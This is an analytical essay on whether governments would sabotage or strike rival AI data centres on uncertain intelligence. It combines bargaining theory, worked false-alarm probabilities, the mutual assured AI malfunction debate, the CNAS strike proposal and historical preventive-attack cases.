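War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on such a split.

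One reason states fight instead of reaching a deal is that leaders know things their rivals don't, and have reasons to lie about them. If both states are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and a more accurate picture of both armies. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

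Beijing's message about the campus has the same weakness. Beijing loses nothing by saying that no training is under way there, and would say so whether or not it was true. In Fearon's model, a rational rival ignores such announcements. A power meter or an inspector can provide evidence that depends less on Beijing's honesty, so monitoring helps reduce this cause of war.

Fearon's other explanation for war is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise. If Washington expects China to be much stronger in a year, China might promise to be generous then, but nobody could force it to keep its word. Both governments could know everything about each other's training and still have this problem. Monitoring could even lead to an attack, since a government that hasn't noticed a coming shift in power has no reason to fight over it.

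Powell (2006) traces both preventive and preemptive wars to large, rapid shifts in power. According to the political scientist Levy, war can result even if the rising state doesn't overtake its rival, because a limited shift is enough to weaken the stronger state's bargaining position. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that unenforceable promises are a bigger danger than secrecy.

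### Fear of a surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational adversaries could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His best-known illustration is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

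Schelling asked whether each side's fear of attack increases the other's. In an invented example, each government has a 5% chance of attacking for its own reasons, and each percentage point of risk it sees from the other side adds half a point to its own. Each government's chance of attacking rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and levels off at 10%. If each point added 0.8 points instead, the chance would level off at 25%.

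An advantage in striking first makes the problem worse. In Fearon's $100 dispute, suppose that whichever state attacks first wins 60% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $40, and the two states can still find a split that satisfies both. If the first attacker wins 75% of the time, attacking first is worth $55. Both states would then want at least $55, so no peaceful split would satisfy both.

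Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first causes many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about this advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer deals are acceptable to both sides. He also cites Powell's argument that Schelling's spiral of mutual fear can't occur between rational adversaries, though leaders several days into a crisis may not be rational in Powell's sense.

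In the Taiwan crisis, if American analysts often mistook harmless campuses for dangerous ones, China would have reason to fear an attack even when it was doing nothing unusual. More accurate American monitoring would reduce that fear, provided that Beijing knew how accurate the monitoring was.

### Attacking on a suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study shifts in power that a state brings about deliberately, for instance by investing in a weapon. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of attack deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is too late to stop. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

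The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was based on weak evidence. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in 2002, based almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of direct evidence didn't surprise the agencies because Iraq had hidden earlier programmes so well.

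A state can choose whether to invest in training a large model, and it could partly hide that investment. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps expects the main danger to come from a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage considers speed itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

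### How sure must a government be?

A simple rule can show how much evidence a government would need before attacking. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real and *L* the loss it would cause. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it attacks, it pays a cost *K*, which includes any retaliation. The attack succeeds with probability *s*, so an expected loss of *p*(1 − *s*)*L* remains. Attacking is the cheaper choice when *K* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

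*p* > *K* ÷ (*sL*)

Suppose *L* is 100 units and an attack would succeed 80% of the time. A government that puts the harm from attacking, *K*, at 20 units would attack once *p* exceeded 25%, while one that puts it at 40 would attack only above 50%. If an attack seemed likely to start a nuclear war, *K* could exceed *sL*, and then no evidence would be strong enough to justify attacking.

Backups raise the threshold too. If the rival keeps copies of its partly trained model elsewhere, an attack might have only a 40% chance of success. A government that rates the downside of attacking at 20 would then also need *p* to exceed 50%.

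The probability of a real threat, *p*, depends on how accurate the monitoring is. Suppose that 5% of crises like the one over Taiwan involve a real threat, meaning a training run that would soon give the rival a decisive advantage. Suppose also that the monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of those cases and a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 crises, it would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so *p* after an alarm would be 45 ÷ 140, or about 32%. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, there would be only 9.5 false alarms for the same 45 true ones, and *p* after an alarm would be about 83%.

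| False-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm | *p* after an alarm | Chance of attack, 25% threshold | Chance of attack, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 14% | 0 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 83% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Better monitoring makes the government with the 25% threshold less likely to attack. It attacks after every alarm with either system, but the better system raises fewer alarms, so mistaken attacks fall from 95 to 9.5 per 1,000 crises. The government with the 50% threshold never attacks with the worse system, because an alarm raises *p* to only 32%. With the better system, it attacks in about 5.5% of crises, and about one in six of those attacks is a mistake.

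The better system reduces the more cautious government's own expected loss from 5 units per crisis to about 3.6, even with its losses from the attacks included. But people in Inner Mongolia or Taiwan would assess the system differently, because these figures leave out their losses.

Two nuclear-armed states presumably have high thresholds for attacking, since any attack could lead to a nuclear war. This fits with Burdette and Demelash (2025), who consider war over advanced AI unlikely in absolute terms in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. So the United States and China probably resemble the 50% government more than the 25% one. More accurate monitoring could then make them willing to attack when they wouldn't have been with poor monitoring. If their thresholds are above 83%, they wouldn't attack after a single alarm from either system.

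For a given budget, using stricter criteria to cut false alarms also generally means missing more real threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes a warning system that can make either error, mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. If engineers had to let detection fall to 60% to get false alarms down to 1%, an alarm would still raise *p* to about 76%, but the system would miss 20 of the 50 real threats instead of 5.

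### Is there time for a second look?

With the worse system, a second independent observation can help almost as much as better equipment. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a real threat by nine (90% ÷ 10%), and each all-clear divides them by nine. A second alarm would raise *p* from 32% to about 81%, while an all-clear would return it to the original 5%.

Suppose the government with the 25% threshold waits for a second alarm before it attacks. In 1,000 crises it would attack 50 times instead of 140, and only 9.5 of those attacks would be mistakes. But it would also fail to attack 4.5 real threats that it would have attacked after the first alarm. A second look makes the government with the 50% threshold more likely to attack. It would never attack after one alarm, but it would attack after two, which happens in 5% of crises.

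If a rival's training run has months to go, the president can order more images and question more informants before deciding whether to attack. But at the largest sites, the first finding might leave only five days, and another round of images and analysis takes nine. The president would then have to decide with the probability still at 32%. A government with a 25% threshold would attack, although a second observation would have given an all-clear in 64% of such cases.

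A second observation adds much less if it could be wrong for the same reason as the first. If one satellite's photo of warm cooling units misleads analysts, another satellite's photo of the same units the next day probably will too. If a second alarm is certain to follow the first, *p* stays at 32%. A stolen training log would be more useful because it comes from a different kind of source, though the rival could have planted it.

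### Certain about the building, unsure of its purpose

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American analysts had already seen it in satellite images but did not know what it was, partly because Syria had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof. In the spring before the attack, Israel gave Washington photographs from inside the building, which showed a nuclear reactor much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea.

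The photographs didn't show what the reactor was for. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that they had high confidence the building was a reactor, but low confidence it was part of a weapons programme. They suspected it was meant for a bomb because it seemed badly suited to producing electricity, but they had found no plant for separating plutonium from its fuel and no sign of work on a warhead. President George W. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he couldn't justify an attack unless his agencies called it a weapons programme. He preferred diplomacy, so Israel attacked on its own.

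The two governments had much the same evidence but decided differently, which the rule can explain by their different thresholds. Israel borders Syria and had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, so its *L* was larger. Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that didn't exist, and a second mistake would have damaged him badly.

Governments would often be in this position with data centres, because training has many more innocent uses than a hidden reactor. Suppose that a campus with no dangerous project has a 50% chance of being used to train an ordinary model. If a power meter as accurate as the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated (96% detection, 1% false alarms) indicated training there, the probability of a dangerous run would rise only from 5% to about 9%. That increase would be of little use in deciding whether to bomb the campus, even though the meter detects training reliably.

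### Would a rival still train in secret if it expected detection?

The calculations so far kept the share of real threats at 5%, however good the monitoring was. This is the model's biggest simplification, because a rival that expects to be detected may not start the run, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of perfectly visible investments. Suppose the better system reduced the share of real threats from 5% to 1%. Only 48% of alarms would then be true, so the government with the 50% threshold would never attack. The government with the 25% threshold would attack in fewer than 2% of crises.

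Deterrence could therefore reverse the earlier result for the cautious government. With the worse system, a rival could start a dangerous run in up to 10% of crises without making alarms convincing enough for that government to attack. The better system would lower that limit to 1.1%.

Deterrence also requires that detection come early enough to act on and that restraint make the rival safer. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a government that detects a run only after the rival has trained and copied the model has learned of it too late to prevent it. A rival that expects to finish before it is detected has little to fear from even a good detector. And if harmless campuses set off as many alarms as dangerous ones, the rival would risk an attack whether or not it trained the model, so it would have little reason to hold back.

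The model has other limitations. It gives a government only two choices, whereas a real one could also negotiate, impose sanctions or speed up its own training. It covers a single campus, but with 20 campuses and a 1% false-alarm rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. It leaves out what a frightened rival might do, such as attack first. And nobody can measure *K*, *s* or *L* precisely, so a leader could choose numbers that justify what she already wanted.

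### Monitoring that reveals too much

A rival may refuse monitoring that would prove its innocence. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state may arm itself and another monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack, or to win an arms race, than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states can't reach an agreement.

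In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, even if cheating would quickly give one of them a decisive new weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. As long as the agreement held, both would save the cost of an arms race. On this theory, fast AI progress alone wouldn't prevent an agreement, but the secrets that inspectors might learn could. The model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, which is optimistic for AI.

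Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear weapons inspectors. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him, so anyone who inspected it would learn how he was guarded. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed inspectors mostly at his palaces and at that office, which senior American officials took as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if Iraq could have proved it was not hiding weapons without endangering Saddam, it could have accepted the most intrusive inspections and avoided the war.

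States sometimes oppose inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain did so partly because inspections would have shown how few military supplies it had. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Similarly, a government whose new chips kept failing might refuse inspectors even if it was training nothing dangerous.

Better-designed inspections can solve part of the problem. In talks with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. Its negotiators later designed a sensor for the gate of a missile factory. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. The two governments signed the treaty in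 1987.

It would be hard to inspect a data centre without learning its secrets. Daley notes that someone checking the size of a training run might also find out how quickly a country can put chips to use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. All of this would help an attacker choose targets. Even a series of short signed statements from chips could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI.

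Daley expects this to become a vicious circle, in which a state that fears spying shares less, so its rival becomes less certain and asks for more. Better analytical tools could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about small satellites and AI in arms control generally. Daley suggests letting the inspected state check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a rival government.

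In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because they think military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. They would rather have leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI easier to recognise.

### When spying looks like preparation for sabotage

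Without an agreement, American spies might break into the computers at the Inner Mongolia campus to find out what it is training. Chinese officials could easily mistake this for the start of an attack, because spies and saboteurs both begin by finding a flaw in the software, stealing an administrator's password and installing a hidden program so they can return. A spy would then copy the training logs, while a saboteur would wait for an order to delete the checkpoints, corrupt the training data or switch off the cooling. Engineers who discovered the hidden program would know that the intruder could do damage, but not whether the intruder intended to.

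Spying has led to sabotage before. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel first used software to map the computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. That map helped them build Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges there.

Investigators can sometimes infer an intruder's purpose from the choice of target. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure such as power and water systems. They concluded this partly because many of the group's targets had little value for ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. The same reasoning wouldn't help at an AI laboratory, which has plenty worth stealing.

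How much a break-in should alarm China depends on how routine it considers such spying. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States is preparing an attack, and a 90% chance of finding an American program in the campus computers if it is. If Beijing thinks there would be a 60% chance of finding one even if the Americans only wanted to watch, the discovery should raise its estimate of an attack from 5% to just 7%. If it thinks that 60% figure should be 10%, its estimate should rise to 32%. If Beijing knew that American spies had been watching Chinese laboratories for years, finding them would therefore cause less alarm than a first break-in on the fourth day of the crisis.

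## Would a government attack AI data centres on such evidence?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to break into each other's AI laboratories, and think the fear of sabotage could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it is finished, and this prospect may deter it from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

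Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers can't accept a rival building superintelligence, because the rival could use it against everyone else if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They also think large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has announced it.

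They describe an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so the finished model is disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt the data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

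Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They want each side to understand the ladder in advance, so neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people.

The first step has to supply the evidence for all the others, and Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a government might sabotage a site that only runs a chatbot. They propose using the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would help rivals tell destabilising projects from ordinary services. Later, AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was keeping to its declared limits. But AI Frontiers objects that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive only after the dangerous advances they are meant to detect.

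### Milder attacks need less evidence

Under the rule from the previous section, a government attacks once the probability of a real threat exceeds the cost of attacking divided by the loss the attack is expected to prevent. Each step on the ladder has its own cost and chance of success, so each has its own threshold. The costs and chances in this table are invented, and the government's loss from a successful rival project is again 100 units.

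| Response | Cost | Chance of success | Threshold | Expected loss if the threat is 32% likely | Expected loss if the threat is 83% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | – | – | 32 | 83 |
| Secret sabotage | 5 | 30% | 17% | 27 | 63 |
| Open cyberattack | 15 | 50% | 30% | 31 | 57 |
| Missiles | 60 | 80% | 75% | 66 | 77 |

At a 32% probability, which is what one alarm from the worse monitoring system gave, secret sabotage has the lowest expected loss. At 83%, an open cyberattack does. Missiles are never the best first choice, which fits the authors' view that they would probably be unnecessary. But if the cyberattack at 83% visibly failed, missiles would then have a lower expected loss than doing nothing (77 against 83). A government could therefore escalate from sabotage to missiles without having planned to.

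The table also suggests that most mistakes would involve secret sabotage. A government that ordered it after every alarm from the worse system would do so 140 times in 1,000 crises, and 95 of those 140 sites would be harmless. Officials might accept those odds because each mistake seems minor. The victims might disagree, particularly if they found the intrusion and couldn't tell whether it was the second step or preparation for the fourth.

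### Is the threat frightening enough?

As AI Frontiers points out, MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. A rival that tries and fails loses some chips, some time and perhaps a model.

Sabotage is a mild punishment for a gamble with such a large prize. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from a successful project and lose 20 if a rival sabotaged it. The gamble is worth taking unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 100 ÷ (100 + 20), or 83%. If failure instead meant nuclear destruction and a loss of 1,000 units, a chance of just over 9% would be enough to deter the state. So MAD can work even when each side seriously doubts that the other would retaliate, but MAIM works only if sabotage is very likely. A monitoring system that detects 90% of dangerous runs, combined with cyberattacks that succeed half the time,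 would stop only 45% of them.

The ladder offers a way around this, because its last step is to threaten much more than the AI project, but that threat is hard to make credible. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American think tank RAND questioned whether such threats would be credible and where the threshold for carrying them out would lie. If a president threatened to risk nuclear war over a training run, Beijing might reasonably expect him to back down once the run was under way.

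Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because AI development has no moment as recognisable as a nuclear attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims that lead to two conclusions. The argument depends on several things being true at once. For example, a government must fear a rival's superintelligence, be willing to attack, and be able to make the attack work. If each of these had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only 34%.

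Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which defends deterrence by comparing it with the alternatives. The original paper had considered three: letting companies race with few restrictions, agreeing to halt development, and trying to build superintelligence first in a single government-backed project. It argued that the government-backed project would invite sabotage and that a halt would be hard to verify. Both points are plausible, but deterrence needs much of the same verification as a halt, because a government that can't tell whether a rival has halted also can't tell when to carry out its threat.

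### Where is the line?

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project that reaches recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a line drawn at recursive self-improvement comes too late, because the project might succeed before a rival noticed and decided what to do. He wants states to act on earlier signs. However, an earlier line would cover more ordinary development, since nearly every leading laboratory already uses AI to help build its next model.

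METR's study of Anthropic shows that even a precise threshold would be hard to apply. If the United States and China had agreed to treat any laboratory working at twice its normal pace as a threat, METR's headline figure would put Anthropic just below the threshold. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks would put it far below or well above, so American and Chinese officials could both cite the study to support opposing positions.

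A line based on compute would be easier to check, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a site has. Yet it would become a poorer measure of what governments fear each time a better training method reduced the compute needed. A government could instead keep its line vague, as nuclear powers often do, and hope that its rival stays well away from it. But AI companies approach the line every time they train a larger model, so they would either ignore a vague threat or stop work that nobody had meant to forbid.

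### False alarms and missed threats

AI Frontiers makes the most detailed case that MAIM fails for lack of good evidence. In its example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and American analysts wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead in AI. Officials in Washington start their sabotage plans, or the plans start automatically, and China retaliates. In its example of a missed threat, American spies overlook a powerful new type of model, and China builds superintelligence before anyone responds.

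The article traces such errors to four problems. Chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies and inspectors to follow. The work takes place at many laboratories, some with several sites. And spying can cause the crisis it is meant to prevent, since an agent who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it. A Chinese laboratory that caught an American spy with its training code would have good reason to think the spy was there to help an American competitor.

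These problems reinforce one another. A dozen or more American laboratories are developing frontier models, according to the article. Suppose China watched 12 of them and had a 5% chance each month of wrongly concluding that a given laboratory was close to a breakthrough. If the errors were independent, it would have at least one false alarm in 46% of months. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but China would then miss more real breakthroughs or notice them later.

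An anxious government that receives such a warning can wait for better information or attack. The article argues that it might attack even if it was unsure, because it could expect to recover from retaliation but not from permanent domination by a rival. The rival may foresee this and attack first to protect its project, and the first government may anticipate that too. Uncertainty about a model that might not exist could therefore drive the same spiral that Schelling described.

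The argument is convincing on the danger of acting on chip counts alone, but it rests on strong assumptions about how governments behave. A government that feared both errors equally would not necessarily attack. It could speed up its own research, protect its most important networks or call the other government. The article also treats superintelligence as almost guaranteeing global dominance. If the first country to build it gained only a temporary lead, missing the breakthrough would be a serious intelligence failure but would hardly justify war.

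Its author would keep MAIM, but wants governments to track talent and energy as well and to set clear thresholds for action. More indicators would help if they were reasonably independent and analysts assessed them together. If any single indicator could trigger an attack, adding more would just increase false alarms.

### What if the project is in many places?

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that sabotage is relatively easy. That may be right for a single large campus. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers a future in which a large part of the economy depends on a few dozen very large campuses, which defence planners would have to protect against sabotage, cyberattacks and missiles. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

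Those sites were outside the United States. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centres to stay within their own borders, where an attack would strike a nuclear power's homeland. It thinks this protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

Spreading the work out would protect them further. Suppose a rival keeps up-to-date copies of its unfinished model at ten sites, any of which could eventually complete it. If an attacker had an 80% chance of disabling each site independently, it would have only an 11% chance of disabling all ten. If the attack did 20 units of harm to the attacker and the possible loss it was meant to prevent was 100, no amount of evidence would then justify it. The attacker's real chance of success would be lower, since it would also have to know about every site.

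An attacker might settle for delay. Disabling eight of ten equal sites would make the remaining work take five times as long, and a government might think a few extra months worth having. But this assumes the rival would keep the same plans after the attack. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq secretly set up a much larger weapons programme, though historians disagree about how far the bombing was responsible. A state that had lost its data centres could decide that AI was now its most urgent military project, and build the next ones where satellites were less likely to find them.

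Secretly sabotaging the training itself wouldn't require the attacker to find every building, but it might not deter the rival, because it would be less visible. Training runs fail for many reasons, so the developer might blame a disappointing model on its own engineers. The rival state would then have no reason to behave differently next time, because it wouldn't know it had been punished.

### When does sabotage pay?

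RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to examine the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The study starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. In the study's version, cooperation gives the two countries the most economic growth, but they sabotage each other if the game is played only once.

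These invented payoffs show why:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US sabotages** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and nothing from cooperation. So sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and China is in the same position.

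Repeating the study's game can change the answer. Suppose that after each round there is a 50% chance of another, and that a country that discovers sabotage retaliates in every later round. Steady cooperation is worth 6 in total. Sabotage is worth only 5 if the victim always notices, because the saboteur gets 4 once and 1 in each later round. But if the victim notices only a quarter of the time, sabotage is worth 6.8. At these payoffs, cooperation can be sustained only if the victim notices at least half the time. Governments therefore need evidence about sabotage as well as about training, and a program that ruins a training run without leaving a trace is hard to deter.

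The study also models "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. If such a weapon raised the payoff for unanswered sabotage from 4 to 10 in this example, sabotage would be worth 11 even if it were certain to be detected. Cooperation would break down because one round would matter more than all the later ones. The example leaves out nuclear retaliation, which would make sabotage less attractive. The RAND study considers a preemptive strike separately.

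*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of policy exercises about the period just after the development of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the American government to bypass its usual procedures.

Those procedures include the arguments between agencies that took three of the nine days in the observer's timetable. Skipping them would get the finding to the president in six days, but it would also remove the stage at which someone might point out that the campus had served customers until last week. The officials who most feared being second would therefore be the most likely to act on unchallenged evidence. However, an exercise can't show what leaders would do with real lives at stake.

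### The CNAS proposal

Newspapers took up the question of attacking Chinese data centres in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* in late August. The report, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, examined how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China.

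Its recommendations include having officials rehearse a crisis to find out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project, and developing a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and when AI systems pass important performance thresholds. Stokes discusses interventions including diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes. The strikes could be preventive, coming before China had AGI.

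Stokes ranks these options by risk, much as the MAIM ladder does. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and says missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The government would have to weigh the danger of a general war when deciding which facilities to attack and with what.

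Press coverage often made the report sound more definite than it is. CNAS examines what would follow if AGI arrived and makes no forecast about whether it will, but TechRadar wrote that the report presents AGI as inevitable and put the word "bomb" in its headline. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, more accurately describes the proposal as a call to begin preparing drills.

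At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, but he did not say what would be enough. He compared this task to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked out the consequences for policy.

His report gives some reasons to set a high bar for an attack. He writes that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might not always work. That reduces the loss an attack could prevent. He also finds that China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and may remain so, which makes it less likely that any given Chinese data centre is part of a bid for AGI. Finally, he warns that AGI might not arrive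 at a distinct, observable moment, in which case spies might never be able to tell the president clearly that it was close.

To justify a strike, American agencies would need to show at least that the project was real, that it was near success, that success would seriously harm the United States and that the attack would stop it. Satellites could help show that the project was real and, if they had found all the sites, could help a little in showing that an attack would stop it. Evidence for the other two points would depend heavily on people or programs inside Chinese laboratories. Yet Stokes himself notes that for decades the United States hasn't organised its intelligence services to collect technological secrets.

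### Criticism from both countries

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how someone might use them in the future. He objects to the kind of evidence as well as the amount. Even with a perfect record of everything in the Inner Mongolia campus today, a government would still have to predict what China would do with the model next year.

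TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China could use the same reasoning to justify bombing American data centres. The second question is awkward for anyone who defends preventive strikes in general terms. American companies are ahead, so by that logic China currently has the stronger motive.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It argued that if governments could call any supercomputer, chip factory or power grid a strategic threat, the global digital order would collapse. It also noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later worked in the White House, and warned that the proposal might enter official policy.

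A state newspaper has reasons to make a think-tank report look like a government plan, but the worry still gives some indication of how such proposals sound in Beijing. Officials there who had read the report before the Taiwan crisis might think an attack on Inner Mongolia more likely. Deterrence depends on their believing this, but the same belief could persuade them that they had to act first.

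The editorial calls the proposed strike "preemptive", a stronger claim than Stokes makes. The difference matters in law. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments accept that a state may also act when an attack is clearly about to happen. Far fewer accept attacks against a danger that might develop later. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak. Attacking a half-trained model would be even harder to justify, since the model has no warhead and many of its capabilities are useful to civilians.

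### The last time Washington considered it

The United States has considered a preventive attack on a Chinese technology programme before. In 1963 and 1964, officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson discussed ways to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, including bombing its facilities and acting jointly with the Soviet Union.

American evidence about China's nuclear programme in 1964 had much the same strengths and weaknesses as evidence about data centres. In August of that year, analysts correctly concluded from satellite photographs that a site in western China was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. But they thought China lacked the material for a bomb and that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October, using uranium rather than the plutonium the analysts had expected.

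In September, Johnson's senior advisers had agreed that they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack. Better information about the date would probably not have changed their minds. They had little doubt that China was trying to build a bomb. One State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which might only delay the bomb.

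Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, and one of its diplomats asked an American official how the United States would react. The Soviet Union didn't attack either. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons. These few cases suggest that the victim's ability to retaliate matters more than the quality of the evidence.

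Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner permanent control over everyone else could fairly object that the comparison fails, because China's first bomb posed no such threat. But a president would have the least direct evidence for that prediction of permanent control.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Another response is to make sure that a country could survive its rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose strengthening the American AI industry against disruption and developing defences against AI-enabled military forces. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond, and Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

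In the threshold rule, better defences reduce the loss that a rival's AI could cause. For the cautious government in the previous section, an attack costs 40 units and succeeds 80% of the time. With a possible loss of 100, it attacks when the threat is more than 50% likely. If its defences cut the loss to 60, the threshold rises to 83%. A single alarm from the better monitoring system doesn't raise the estimated likelihood quite that high, so the government can wait for a second look.

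Resilience also discourages attacks. Backups and spare capacity make sabotage less likely to succeed, so a rival would need stronger evidence before attempting it.

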